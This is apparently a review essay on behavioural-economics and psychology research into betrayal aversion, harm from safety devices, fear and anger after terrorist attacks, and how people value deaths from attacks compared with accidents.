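On average, the minimum chance participants would accept was 54 percent in the trust game, 32 percent in the shared lottery and 37 percent in the private lottery. A betrayal cost of $1 would produce almost exactly the private lottery's figure, although nobody in that lottery could be betrayed. Ordinary dislike of risk also raises the minimum, so a figure above 29 percent is evidence of betrayal aversion only if it also exceeds the figure for a matching lottery.

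Participants required a 54 percent chance of the good outcome in the trust game and a 32 percent chance in the shared lottery, a gap of 22 percentage points. The gamble is worth $11.78 on average at 54 percent and $10.24 at 32 percent, so participants wanted about $1.54 more in expected value before they would depend on a person instead of a marble. A risk-neutral person would ask for 54 percent only if *b* were nearly $4.

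Bohnet and Zeckhauser considered other possible causes of the gap. People might dislike giving up control, find it tiring to judge a stranger's character, fear judging it wrongly, or not want to put someone else in an awkward position. They could not rule these out with their own data, because a person's minimum acceptable probability doesn't show which part of the gamble they dislike. They preferred the betrayal explanation because employers in other experiments paid to punish workers who had accepted a high wage and then shirked, which a dislike of losing control would not explain.

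### Six countries

Bohnet, Greig and colleagues (2008) ran the experiment with 688 students in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland and Turkey, and added the American results from 2004. They scaled the prizes to local pay for student research assistants. Across the six countries, the lowest chance of a good outcome that participants would accept averaged 55 percent in the trust game and 40 percent in the shared lottery.

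| Country | Trust game | Shared lottery | Gap in points | Second players who shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oman | 72% | 47% | 25 | 32% |
| United States | 54% | 32% | 22 | 29% |
| Turkey | 49% | 33% | 16 | 46% |
| Switzerland | 51% | 40% | 11 | 28% |
| China | 58% | 49% | 9 | 29% |
| Brazil | 51% | 43% | 8 | 35% |

The gap had the same direction in every country but was statistically significant in only four, and in one of those, Switzerland, it was only weakly significant on one of the two tests. In Brazil and China it could have been due to chance. This is weak evidence that Brazilians and Chinese don't mind betrayal, because each Chinese group had just 21 people, too few to reliably detect a moderate effect.

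The Turkish results show how betrayal aversion can cost people money. Almost half of the Turkish second players were willing to share, which made the gamble worth $11.22 on average with the American prize amounts. The average Turkish participant still asked for a slightly higher chance that the second player would share.

In surveys, Brazilians report some of the lowest levels of trust in the world, yet their gap was the smallest among the six countries. Bohnet and colleagues point out that people may distrust strangers because they expect bad treatment, not because they would find it especially painful. The experiment tries to separate these two reasons by letting participants set their own condition for taking the risk, regardless of how they expect others to behave.

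### Safety devices that cause harm

People seem to react to some failures of safety products much as they react to betrayal by a person, even though a product can't decide to betray anyone. In 2003 Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff asked people to choose between two equally priced cars with different air bags. In a serious crash, the driver of the first car had a 2 percent chance of dying from the impact. The driver of the second had a 1 percent chance of dying from the impact and a 0.01 percent chance of being killed by the air bag inflating.

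In 10,000 serious crashes, 200 drivers of the first car would die, compared with 101 drivers of the second. More than two-thirds of participants still chose the first car. They understood the numbers. When Koehler and Gershoff offered a plain choice between a 2 percent risk and a 1.01 percent risk, with no mention of a harmful air bag, people picked the lower one. Versions with vaccines and smoke alarms gave similar results.

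Many participants probably rejected the second car because of what its air bag might do, without comparing the totals. The second car has 100 fewer deaths from impact and one death from the air bag, so anyone who weighed those figures and still preferred the first car would have to consider death by air bag at least 100 times as bad as death by impact. The choices were hypothetical, and some people might look at the totals more carefully when buying a real car.

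One explanation is that people apply a sensible rule, not to reward betrayals of trust, where it doesn't fit. Refusing to rehire a dishonest guard discourages other guards from being dishonest, but refusing an air bag mainly endangers the driver. In *Betrayal aversion is reasonable*, Koehler and Gershoff (2005) disagreed that the rule is misapplied here and suggested that avoiding this kind of failure may be reasonable. A driver who would feel distress at sitting behind an air bag that might kill them has some reason to avoid it, though it is doubtful that this distress could outweigh a doubled risk of death in a crash.

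Small changes in the description can weaken the effect. A column in Newsday describes a version in which the extra 0.01 percent came from other factors that might increase the force of the air bag. Most participants then chose the safer car, although the driver would die in much the same way. Koehler and Gershoff (2011), in *Safety First?*, tested whether emotion was responsible. Across five studies, more people chose the safer product in each of these conditions:

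- the device failed to act instead of actively doing harm
- participants saw pleasant images
- participants saw the risks in a visual form
- participants were choosing for someone else
- participants had an intuitive style of thinking

Most of these results fit the idea that people react to the thought of being harmed by something meant to protect them. Choosing for someone else, for instance, makes that thought less personal. The result for intuitive thinkers is more surprising, since one might expect them to rely more on their feelings and so avoid the air bag more often.

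A later Brazilian study reproduced the main effect but not these details. Caldeira, Albino and colleagues (2015), in *Influência da aversão à traição sobre o comportamento do consumidor*, gave 525 students the choice between cars in three experiments. Students who heard of a possible air-bag failure were less inclined to choose the safer car. Their choices did not differ significantly whether the air bag killed the driver by inflating too hard, killed the driver because the steering column pushed it forward, or failed to inflate. Choosing for strangers rather than for themselves also made no significant difference.

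Caldeira and colleagues suggest that Brazilians may distinguish less between themselves and others because their culture is less individualistic than American culture, but they did not test this. The experiment comparing types of failure may also have been too small to detect a difference, with 154 students divided among four groups. The air bag that inflated too hard produced the largest shift, about 2.4 points on a seven-point scale, compared with about 1.6 points for the one that failed to inflate. The evidence is therefore stronger for a general aversion to faulty safety devices than for the claim that people object mainly to devices that actively do harm.

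### When people trust more than they gamble

Other researchers have found the opposite of betrayal aversion. In *Betrayal aversion versus principled trustfulness*, Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2011) gave students at Cornell University $5 each. The students could keep the money or hand it to an anonymous partner. If they handed it over, the sum grew to $20, and the partner either returned $10 or kept everything. The students also decided whether to bet $5 on drawing a white ball from an urn for a $10 prize. One of the two decisions would be carried out.

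The researchers told each student the exact odds, which were the same for the partner and the urn. When the chance of winning was 80 percent, 70 percent of students trusted their partner and 77.5 percent bet on the urn, a difference small enough to be due to chance. When it was 46 percent, the risky option was worth $4.60 on average, less than the $5 students could keep. At those odds, 54.3 percent of students trusted their partner, but only 28.6 percent bet on the urn.

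Fetchenhauer and Dunning argue that people dislike being betrayed but, once they face a specific person, dislike openly signalling distrust even more. In Bohnet and Zeckhauser's experiment, participants instead named the odds they would want from a whole group of possible partners, which is closer to deciding whether to enter such a relationship. Another experiment by Fetchenhauer and Dunning's team supports this explanation. Over 60 percent of students handed over their money when they already had a partner, compared with about 35 percent when they would get a partner only if they chose to trust.

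The prizes also differed. A Cornell student who kept the $5 left the partner with nothing, while in Bohnet and Zeckhauser's game the partner received $10 even if the participant played safe. Some Cornell students may have trusted their partners simply to avoid being selfish. Fetchenhauer and Dunning think this is plausible but cite evidence against it. In a related experiment, 57 percent of people trusted a partner and 25 percent bet on a coin toss. When the toss also gave another person the same prizes as the trust game would have, the share who bet rose only to 28 percent.

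Evans and Krueger (2017), in *Ambiguity and expectation-neglect in dilemmas of interpersonal trust*, also found people more willing to trust than to take an equivalent risk alone. In Fetchenhauer and Dunning's Cornell study, better odds raised betting on the urn by about 49 percentage points but raised trust by only about 16, an increase that could have been due to chance. Evans and Krueger, by contrast, found that odds affected trust more than they affected solitary gambles.

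Organisations make both kinds of decision. A security office writing rules for future contractors is setting conditions for a group of people it hasn't met, as in Bohnet and Zeckhauser's experiment. A supervisor deciding whether to search a particular colleague's bag is in a situation closer to that of the Cornell students. If the laboratory results carry over, an organisation could write rules that are too suspicious while its staff trust the people they deal with in person too much.

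### Vague odds and a difficult question

A different objection is that people may dislike unknown odds more than they dislike betrayal. Economists call unknown odds ambiguity, and many people avoid it even when nobody could betray them. The odds that a stranger will share may seem vaguer than the odds of drawing a white marble. Evans and Krueger note that this problem affects much of the research, since participants usually have to guess the odds in trust experiments but know them in gambling experiments.

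Bohnet and colleagues argued that their method avoids the problem. Their participants did not know the odds in any version, and the minimum they stated should not depend on their guess about the real figure. Someone who would accept a 40 percent chance but no lower should say 40 percent, whatever figure is in the envelope.

But this holds only for people who obey the substitution axiom, part of the standard theory of rational choice under risk. The axiom requires that someone who is indifferent between $10 and a 40 percent gamble stays indifferent when either is a possible prize in a larger gamble. The experiment is itself a larger gamble of this kind, because participants first wait to learn the real odds and then may have to wait for the result.

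Polipciuc (2022) reviews the dispute in *Group identity and betrayal* and reports that many people break the axiom. Li, Turmunkh and Wakker showed in a 2020 theoretical analysis that, for those people, a higher minimum in the trust game could come from attitudes to ambiguity, the complexity of the task or different beliefs about the odds. Betrayal aversion might therefore explain much, some or none of the gap that Bohnet and Zeckhauser measured.

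The question is also hard to understand. In a study by the economist Simone Quercia, at most 40 percent of participants in the deciding role answered a similar set of test questions correctly at the first attempt. Bohnet and Zeckhauser corrected mistakes before their experiment began, which helps, but participants could still have had only a rough idea of what a minimum probability means. Quercia also tried an easier method, in which participants chose between the certain sum and the gamble at each probability on a list. The results were similar, so confusion is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

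Polipciuc tried to remove the problem of unequal beliefs. In the lottery version, participants learned that a computer would draw from the real decisions of people in the trust game, so their beliefs about their fellow students' honesty applied equally to both versions. The prizes were tickets in a draw for €100 vouchers. Playing safe earned 10 tickets and taking the risk earned 15 or 5, so a risk-neutral person would ask for at least a (10 − 5) / (15 − 5), or 50 percent, chance of getting 15.

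Polipciuc ran this experiment twice with first-year business and economics students. In the first session, the average minimum was 61 percent with a human partner and 53 percent with the computer. That gap was borderline significant on a simple test. It was about 15 points in an analysis of a smaller group that adjusted for differences between sittings. In the second session, seven months later, the averages were 58 percent with a partner and 62 percent with the computer, a difference not distinguishable from zero.

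In the second result, the estimate for partners from a student's own teaching group is compatible with a true gap of about −16 to +4 points. That range excludes a gap as large as the six-country average of 15 points, although the prizes were different. Most of the change between the sessions came from the lottery, where students had become more cautious, rather than from greater trust in other people.

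Polipciuc offers possible reasons. Students had up to 40 minutes in the second session instead of 20, so they may have thought more and reacted less emotionally. Some of the weaker students had probably left the course by then. Polipciuc also excluded nearly two-thirds of the deciding players from the first analysis because they had got the test questions wrong, whereas in the second session assistants explained the task until everyone understood it.

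Aimone and Houser (2012) provide better evidence that betrayal itself matters. In *What you don't know won't hurt you*, they kept the probability of betrayal the same and varied whether investors might find out that a partner had betrayed them. The possibility of finding out reduced investment by about a third. This fits the idea that people are trying to avoid the pain of discovering a betrayal. Vague odds can't easily explain it, because the risk came from people in both conditions.

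The economists Jeffrey Butler and Joshua Miller varied what the partner knew. According to Polipciuc, they found that betrayal aversion disappeared or even reversed when participants knew that their partners were unaware of the consequences of their own choices. Such a partner can't intend to cheat anyone, so the reaction seems to depend on perceived intentions, at least when the risk comes from a person.

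A study by Dirk Engelmann and colleagues, which Polipciuc also describes, suggests that the effect is smaller. They used several games to separate the parts of the decision to trust, and told participants that the odds were the same in each game. Betrayal aversion had a separate effect only when people were extremely confident that others would behave well, more confident than people normally are. Together, these experiments suggest that people do dislike being betrayed, but the 15-point gap probably overstates how strong this dislike generally is.

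### Betrayal and hostility

A declared enemy can attack, deceive or kill, but cannot betray a person who never relied on that enemy. Betrayal is therefore different from intentional harm, and the chemical plant provides an example of each combination of the two.

| | Harm from something people relied on | Harm from something nobody relied on |
|---|---|---|
| Someone meant the harm | The night guard plants a bomb | An outsider plants a bomb |
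| Nobody meant the harm | The safety valve jams and the tank bursts | Lightning strikes the tank |

Betrayal aversion applies to the guard and the valve. It does not predict a stronger reaction to the outsider than to the lightning, even though only the outsider meant harm. A stronger reaction to terrorism than to a natural disaster, or to a rival's attack than to an industrial accident, therefore needs a different explanation. Betrayal aversion could even make people react more strongly to some accidents than to some attacks, for example when a vaccine injures the people it was meant to protect.

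In the formula for the minimum acceptable probability, people refuse a risky deal either because the chance of good behaviour, *p*, is low or because the harm of betrayal, *b*, is high. A low *p* is usually enough to explain why people avoid an enemy. If there were only a 5 percent chance that the other player would share, Bohnet and Zeckhauser's gamble would be worth $8.35 on average, and a risk-neutral person would prefer the $10 even without any aversion to betrayal. The harm *b* matters most when the odds are good enough to make relying on someone or something sensible, as they usually are with allies, colleagues and protective equipment.

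Bohnet and colleagues illustrate their findings with political leaders, who they say would rather run a 1 percent risk of dying in an accident than a 0.8 percent risk of being killed by a subordinate. They didn't measure this preference, and the example concerns a subordinate, not an enemy. The experiments give no similar reason to think a leader would accept a higher risk of dying in an accident to avoid a foreign assassin.

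Even when trust has been betrayed, intent can make the harm feel worse. Koehler and Gershoff's 2003 survey, as Bohnet and colleagues describe it, found that people felt worse about intentional betrayals than about accidental failures with the same consequences, and chose heavier punishments for them. Bohnet and Zeckhauser suggest that betrayal costs may help explain why the law treats intentional wrongs more severely than accidental ones. For instance, the parties to a contract can exclude liability for accidents but not for deliberate harm. Betrayal costs can't be the whole explanation, since the law also punishes attacks by strangers, whom the victim had never trusted.

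Some hostile acts involve betrayal. Enemies who sign a ceasefire rely on each other to keep it, and a surprise attack during that time breaks this trust. An attack by an open enemy can also reveal a failure by someone on the victim's own side, such as an official who had promised that the defences would hold. Part of the public's anger may then be a reaction to betrayal by the official, not by the attacker.

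The results with unaware partners make betrayal harder to distinguish from hostility. If people mainly dislike being the target of bad intentions, part of what economists measure as betrayal aversion might also apply to enemies. An experiment could test this by offering people the same odds with three kinds of partner: one who had promised to share, one who had said nothing and one who had announced an intention to cheat if possible. People should demand the best odds from the partner who made the promise if they mainly dislike broken trust, and from the partner who announced the intention to cheat if they mainly dislike bad intentions.

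We also don't know how well games between strangers represent relations between allies. Polipciuc found no difference in betrayal aversion between partners from a student's own teaching group and partners from another, although betrayal by a member of one's own group might be expected to hurt more. Bacine and Eckel, who grouped students by residential college in an earlier study, found more betrayal aversion towards outsiders. These results don't resolve the question, because students who have shared classes for a few months are very different from allies who have shared military secrets for decades.

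Betrayal aversion can be useful where it applies. Aimone and Houser (2011), in *Beneficial Betrayal Aversion*, found that groups with betrayal-averse members achieved more reciprocity and more profitable exchange than groups without them. According to Polipciuc, a likely reason is that people behave more reliably when they know their partner especially dislikes betrayal.

This benefit depends on the other side being able to respond. A guard or an ally may become more careful after learning how badly people would take a betrayal. An air bag can't respond, although its manufacturer can. It is unclear whether an AI system that its operators rely on would be more like the guard or the air bag. An enemy who wants to cause distress has no reason to be more careful, and may even recruit an insider because the betrayal would do additional harm.

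## How fear and anger change the response to an attack

Fear and anger may explain why an outsider's bomb alarms people more than lightning does, which betrayal aversion can't. The two emotions have different effects. After September 11, frightened Americans thought further attacks were more likely, while angry Americans thought them less likely but still favoured tougher policies.

### Dread and signals of more to come

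Psychologists measure dread with a method that Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and others introduced in 1978. They asked people to rate 30 activities and technologies, such as nuclear power, handguns and motor vehicles, on nine seven-point scales. Participants rated, among other things, whether people took on the risk voluntarily, whether it killed people one at a time or in large numbers, and whether people had learned to live with it calmly or dreaded it.

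In later work Slovic used factor analysis, which groups rating scales that rise and fall together, and found that two factors explained most of the differences between hazards. One was the cluster of qualities called dread. The other was how unknown the hazard seemed, with new, invisible and poorly understood dangers scoring highest. The more dread people felt, the higher they rated the risk and the more regulation they wanted, whereas experts' ratings followed yearly deaths more closely.

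None of the nine scales measures whether someone intended the harm. *Alert but less alarmed*, an analysis of Australian surveys, describes terrorism as combining high dread with high unknown risk. Some accidents combine them too. A bomb may therefore frighten people more than a burst valve because it seems less controllable or less familiar, and intent may matter only because it contributes to those impressions.

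Slovic also argued that people react to what an event seems to reveal, which he called its signal value. A train crash can kill many people and cause little disturbance beyond their families, because everyone knows roughly how trains crash. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody at the time, but it led to stricter rules and lasting opposition to nuclear power, because many people took it as a sign that the technology was poorly understood. *The Diffusion of Fear* (Burns and Slovic, 2008) gives the example of the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people and led to a huge effort in research, planning and vaccine stockpiling. Some of that effort was a sensible response to a new danger, since the letters showed that someone had anthrax and was willing to post it.

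### The same casualties from terrorism and from accidents

*Predicting and modelling public response to a terrorist strike* describes how Burns and Slovic tested reactions to terrorism with stories about a theme park. Half the stories involved terrorists, who wanted either to free prisoners or simply to spread fear. In the other half, the incident was either a deliberate crime or unintentional. Each incident was an explosion or the release of an infectious disease, the victims were tourists or government officials, and the number of casualties was 0, 15 or 495. Some of the terrorism stories also included a suicide attacker, and some of the others included negligence.

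Students' answers about risk and their own likely behaviour depended most on whether the incident was terrorism and whether it involved an explosion or a disease. Whether it involved suicide or negligence mattered next most, followed by motive and victims. The number of casualties made little difference after controlling for the other factors.

The study's design probably exaggerates that contrast. Rosoff and John (2009), in *Risk Perception*, report that 121 business students took part, in six groups of about twenty. Each student read sixteen stories, some about terrorism and some not, but the number of casualties varied only between groups. Students could therefore compare terrorism with an accident, but not 15 casualties with 495, and either number may seem terrible on its own.

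People are also insensitive to increases in large death tolls when there is no attacker. *The Risks We Dread* describes experiments in which participants rated their fear, from 0 to 10, of a disease, factory accident or earthquake that would kill 10, 100 or 1,000 people in their town within a week. Fear rose between 10 and 100 deaths (by 1.4 points in the first experiment on disease) but did not rise significantly between 100 and 1,000.

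The theme-park results also suggest that the word "terrorism" has an effect beyond that of intent. A deliberate crime is also intentional, but motive mattered less than whether the incident was terrorism. Students may have imagined an organisation planning more attacks. However, the motive factor also covered what the terrorists wanted, so its low rank is only a rough guide to the effect of intent alone.

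In *The Diffusion of Fear*, Burns and Slovic used these survey results and their own judgments to build a computer simulation of a city of a million adults. They compared three events at a theme park that each killed 500 people.

| Event | Risk signal (0 to 1) | Length of investigation | Share of adults fearful after two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax attack | 1.0 | 60 days | 44% |
| Bomb | 0.8 | 30 days | 24% |
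| Accidental propane explosion | 0.3 | 10 days | 20% |

These percentages come from a model, not from measured reactions. Burns and Slovic chose the risk signals, partly after talking to emergency workers, and the equation for how fast an investigation grows gives the signal a weight of 85 percent and casualties only 10 percent. The model was therefore almost certain to produce more fear after an attack. Even so, the bomb and the propane explosion ended up only 4 percentage points apart. The speed of community support mattered far more. Two months after the anthrax attack, 20 percent of adults were still fearful if support took one day on average, compared with 62 percent if it took five.

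Burns and Slovic note that the 44 percent figure matches a national survey taken two months after September 11, in which 21 percent of people were very afraid and 23 percent somewhat afraid. The match only weakly supports the model, because the survey followed a different, much deadlier attack and may have measured fear differently.

### Fear and anger after September 11

According to appraisal-tendency theory, fear and anger affect judgments of risk in opposite ways, because each emotion comes with a way of seeing events that people carry over to other questions. Frightened people feel uncertain and not in control, so they see more danger. Angry people feel in control and sure about what happened and who did it, so the future seems less dangerous to them.

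Jennifer Lerner, Roxana Gonzalez, Deborah Small and Baruch Fischhoff had seen this pattern in the laboratory. They wanted to know whether it would hold for a real event about which people had strong feelings and plenty of information, according to their account reproduced in *Security Perception* (Schneier, 2008). In November 2001 they surveyed 973 Americans aged 13 to 88, chosen to represent the country.

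*Judged Terror Risk and Proximity to the World Trade Center* (Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2003) describes how researchers randomly assigned each person to an anger, fear or sadness condition. People in the anger condition wrote about what made them most angry about the attacks, then saw a picture and heard a clip of people in an Arab country celebrating. Those in the fear condition wrote about what made them most afraid, and their clip was about the threat of anthrax and bioterrorism. Everyone then estimated the chance that each of eight events would happen to them, and to the average American, in the next twelve months. Five of the events involved terrorism, such as being hurt in an attack, and three were routine risks, such as catching flu.

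*Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* (2003) found that fear increased people's estimates of risk and their plans for precautions, while anger reduced both. The same pattern held for the emotions people already felt. Men gave less pessimistic estimates than women, and differences in emotion explained 60 to 80 percent of that gap.

Anger also increased support for deporting foreigners without valid visas, while fear increased support for better relations with Muslim countries. ScienceNOW's *Emotions Sway View of Terrorism Risk* (2003) reported that angry people saw less risk of further attacks than frightened people did, but supported tougher policies.

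The experiment had no neutral group, so it is stronger evidence that fear and anger have different effects than that anger makes people more optimistic than they would be when calm. The clips also contained different information. Even without causing fear or anger, a warning about anthrax could raise someone's estimate of the danger, and a film of people celebrating the attacks could harden attitudes to foreigners. The similar pattern in people's existing emotions makes it less likely that the different information explains the whole result, although that evidence is only correlational.

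Even the lower estimates were probably far too high. On average, people estimated a 20 percent chance that terrorism would directly affect them in the next year, and a 48 percent chance that it would directly affect the average American, according to The Washington Post's *More Afraid Than We Should Be* (2003). A 20 percent risk for everyone would have meant about 57 million people directly affected. Anger may therefore have made estimates more accurate in this case, but only because most people were overestimating the risk.

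An angry public can demand more action while seeing less danger. One reason is that people want to punish attackers regardless of the chance of another attack. Another is that anger may make a policy seem more likely to work. Fischhoff drew this lesson from a follow-up study and told Medical News Today (2005) that people who let themselves become angry "may exaggerate the probability of success in anti-terror programs".

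Suppose a frightened resident thinks there is a 30 percent chance of another bombing and expects a police raid to cut that risk by a fifth, or 6 percentage points. An angry neighbour puts the chance at only 15 percent but expects the raid to cut it by three-fifths, or 9 points. The neighbour expects more benefit from the raid despite seeing half the danger. An official who saw only a poll on support for the raid could easily conclude that the neighbour was more frightened.

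Anger also leads people to look for causes. In the same national experiment, Small, Lerner and Fischhoff's *Emotion Priming and Attributions for Terrorism* found that people in the anger condition offered more causal explanations for the attacks than people in the sadness condition. When the cause of an incident is unclear, angry people might settle on a culprit before they have enough evidence, but this study did not test this because everyone in it already knew that September 11 was deliberate.

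People can feel anxious or angry about an attack without believing they are in danger themselves. *Public responses to the Salisbury Novichok incident* reports a survey of 500 local people after attackers used the nerve agent Novichok against a former Russian spy and his daughter in the English city in 2018. About 41 percent were at least somewhat anxious and 30 percent were angry, but only 5 percent saw any risk to their own health. Nearly 19 percent said they had deliberately cut down on trips into the city. The survey didn't compare the attack with a chemical accident, so it can't show how much of the anxiety came from knowing the poisoning was intentional.

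### Probability neglect

Besides overestimating the chance of an attack, people can pay too little attention to that chance, a mistake the legal scholar Cass Sunstein named probability neglect. He argued that when a bad outcome arouses strong emotion, people focus on the outcome and respond in much the same way whether it is fairly likely or extremely unlikely. William Burns applied the idea to terrorism in Cato Unbound in 2009. He thought the public concentrates on what an attack could do and hardly considers how likely one is.

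Sunstein relied partly on an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked people what they would pay to avoid a painful electric shock. The median answer was $7 when the chance of a shock was 1 percent and $10 when it was 99 percent, so people would pay less than 50 percent more to avoid a shock that was 99 times as likely. Other participants were asked what they would pay to avoid losing $20 at the same odds, and their median answers were $1 and $18.

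That experiment involved no enemy, so probability neglect is not specific to intentional harm. It would make attacks seem worse than equivalent accidents only if attacks arouse stronger emotions. That is plausible when comparing a bomb with a burst valve, but less plausible when comparing a bomb with a nuclear meltdown.

In *Sacrificing Civil Liberties to Reduce Terrorism Risks*, Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2003) surveyed Harvard Law School students about seven months after September 11. The students feared very severe worst cases, but their best estimates of the risk were closer to the lowest figure they thought possible than to the highest.

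The students also took delays into account. When profiling would single out other passengers for airport searches, 45 percent supported it if the alternative was a ten-minute delay for everyone, and 74 percent if the delay was an hour. But students who thought terrorism more dangerous were no more likely to support profiling. Probability neglect would explain this, but so would strong views about discrimination. The sample was also small, with fewer than 50 students answering each version.

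### Road deaths after September 11

Many Americans stopped flying for a time after the September 11 attacks, and some drove instead. Driving a long distance is more dangerous than flying it, so the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer suspected that fear of flying had caused deaths. He compared the number of fatal road crashes in each month with the average for the same month in 1996 to 2000. The counts were close to that average in the first eight months of 2001, but they stayed above it for the year after the attacks.

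Gigerenzer estimated that there were 1,595 additional road deaths after the September 11 attacks, more than six times the 246 passengers and crew who died aboard the four hijacked planes. *Scales of risk and adaptive 'dread'* (McNamara, Dall and Houston, 2025) is one of many works that repeat his estimate.

The estimate of 1,595 deaths depends heavily on the comparison with earlier years, because it is less than 4 percent of the about 42,000 people who were dying on American roads each year. If population growth or other changes would have raised deaths by 1 percent anyway, the estimate should fall by about 420. The economists Garrick Blalock, Vrinda Kadiyali and Daniel Simon adjusted for trends, weather and other influences and got a higher estimate. They attributed 327 deaths a month in late 2001 to the response to the attacks, and perhaps 2,300 in all.

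The timing of the deaths is another reason to doubt the estimate of 1,595. In an earlier paper, Gigerenzer had estimated 353 extra deaths in the last three months of 2001. Burns (2009), in *Public Response*, puts the half-life of the fall in US air travel at about 90 days, meaning that half of the drop had disappeared after three months. If extra driving had faded at the same rate, slightly more than half of the first year's extra deaths would have come in those three months, and the year's total would have been about 660. The total could have reached 1,595 only if people kept up the extra driving after they started flying again, or if something else caused deaths in 2002.

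Researchers also disagree about why road deaths rose. Jenny Su and colleagues argued in 2009 that stress had made people drive worse. They found no clear nationwide increase in driving, but they found more deaths in the Northeast, near the attacks, and more drivers in fatal crashes cited for alcohol or drugs. Wolfgang Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer replied in 2012 with state-level figures showing that deaths had risen most where driving had risen most. Driving had increased most in states with plenty of highways and cars, and closeness to New York mattered less.

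This regional pattern makes it likely that at least some deaths came from extra driving. Not all the extra driving came from fear, since airlines had cut flights and new security checks made short air trips slower. The figures also don't isolate the effect of intent, because no comparable series of accidental crashes killed the same number of people.

McNamara and colleagues offer a reason why people might fear a plane crash more than an equal risk by car. In their model, a danger that kills many carriers of a gene at once slows the gene's spread more than a danger that kills the same number separately. If a disaster kills a proportion *p* of the carriers, evolution should lead people to treat the risk as larger by a factor of

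α = −ln(1 − p) / p

For a disaster that kills 60 percent of a group, α is about 1.5, so people should fear it about one and a half times as much as an equal risk of dying alone. September 11 killed about one American in 95,000, which makes α only about 0.0005 percent greater than 1, so the formula gives almost no reason to avoid planes. McNamara and colleagues accept that avoiding planes makes no evolutionary sense today unless a large share of someone's close relatives are on the same flight. They suggest that people still have feelings that evolved in small groups. Even if this is right, it explains fear of mass death from any cause, so it doesn't explain why people would fear a massacre more than an equally deadly storm.

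### When hostile intent matters less

In 2019, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider ran survey experiments on the American public that described cyber, conventional or nuclear attacks on the United States with matched effects. Participants were much less willing to retaliate with force after a cyberattack, even when they considered the damage comparable. Since all the attacks were deliberate, this suggests that hostile intent alone doesn't determine how people want to respond.

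Kreps and Schneider call this a firebreak, a threshold that people are reluctant to cross, here between computer attacks and physical force. The result counts against a simple rule that intended harm draws a fixed extra response. Every version involved an attacker, so the result does not show that intent is unimportant. Participants may also have been judging consequences, expecting that bombing a country over a cyberattack would start a wider war.

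Ryan Shandler and colleagues showed people in the United States, Britain and Israel simulated news reports of cyberterrorism, and found strong support for retaliation only when the attacks killed people. Anger, but not anxiety or perceived threat, linked the reports to support for retaliation. A cyberattack that shuts down a power station may therefore draw a milder response than a missile that disables it for just as long, partly because the cyberattack makes people less angry.

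Having an enemy can even be reassuring. Daniel Sullivan, Mark Landau and Zachary Rothschild argued in 2010 that people who feel that chance controls their lives exaggerate the power of their enemies, because a world with an enemy in it seems easier to understand than a random one. In their first study, after being reminded of everyday hazards, people with a low sense of control thought a personal enemy had more influence over their lives. In another, people who were made to feel that they had little control over such hazards believed more strongly that a political opponent was conspiring.

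In their last study, when participants' sense of control was under threat, thinking about an enemy whose power was unclear lowered their estimate of outside dangers and made them feel more in control. Random danger can therefore be harder to bear than danger from an enemy, at least for people who already feel powerless. This agrees with Lerner's finding that angry people saw less risk, since anger also requires someone to blame.

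Sullivan and colleagues did not ask anyone to compare an attack with an accident of the same size, and the enemies in their studies were mostly rivals and opponents who posed no immediate physical threat. Someone who lives beside the chemical plant may find a saboteur easier to understand than a hidden flaw in a valve, but still sleep worse while the saboteur is free.

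## What people would pay to prevent deaths from attacks and from accidents

Studies give only limited support to the idea that people would pay more to prevent deaths from attacks than from accidents. Someone may fear sabotage more than a faulty valve and still pay the same to prevent either. Economists test this by asking people to trade money for safety, or to choose which of two groups of deaths to prevent.

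### The value per statistical life

The value per statistical life is the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their risk of death. A value of $6 million does not mean that anyone would accept certain death for $6 million.

Economists often estimate the value per statistical life from wages. Suppose workers in one job face an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of dying each year and earn $650 more than similar workers in a safer job. Dividing $650 by 1/10,000 gives $6.5 million. Wages reflect real decisions, but they mostly show how people value the risk of accidents at work. For attacks, researchers rely mainly on surveys about hypothetical choices.

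Surveys that ask for dollar amounts can give badly misleading results for rare dangers, because many people name much the same sum whether the cut in risk is large or small. If someone would pay $50 for any improvement in safety, the implied value of preventing one death is $5 million when the cut is 1 in 100,000, but $500 million when it is 1 in 10 million. Terrorism kills few people in most years, so this habit alone could produce an enormous value for preventing a death from it, even among people who don't care whether the harm was intended. Robinson, Hammitt and colleagues (2010), in *Valuing the Risk of Death from Terrorist Attacks*, think something similar happened in a Japanese survey, where people valued preventing a death from a nuclear disaster 60 times as highly as preventing one from the routine burning of fossil fuels.

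### Choosing which deaths to prevent

The economist Kip Viscusi avoided this problem by leaving money out of the choice. In a study published in 2009, he surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,108 Americans. Each question offered two policies that cost the same. In one series, the first policy would prevent deaths from terrorism and the second would prevent a different number of deaths from traffic accidents. Another series compared natural disasters with traffic accidents in the same way. Before the questions on terrorism, he reminded respondents how many people had died on September 11.

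If people split evenly between preventing 100 deaths from one cause and 200 from another, they are treating one death of the first kind as equal to two of the second. Few questions produce an exact tie, so economists fit a statistical model to all the answers. In a common version, the chance that someone picks the terrorism policy is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(aT − bR))

Here *T* is the number of terrorism deaths prevented, *R* is the number of traffic deaths prevented, and *a* and *b* are the weights people give to one terrorism death and one traffic death. When *aT* equals *bR*, *P* is one half. The ratio *a/b* is therefore the number of traffic deaths people treat as equal to one terrorism death.

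Survey respondents valued preventing a terrorism death about as much as preventing a traffic death. They valued preventing a natural-disaster death a little more than half as much as a traffic death, which means they valued preventing a terrorism death almost twice as much as a disaster death. Viscusi inferred this last figure by comparing each with traffic deaths, since the survey didn't ask anyone to choose between terrorism and disasters directly.

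People who think an attack could easily hit them have a selfish reason to favour the terrorism policy. Viscusi therefore asked people about their own risks and adjusted for their answers, but the premium for preventing terrorism deaths over disaster deaths remained. Even people who faced little risk from terrorism valued preventing terrorism deaths much more, according to Vanderbilt Law School, where Viscusi teaches.

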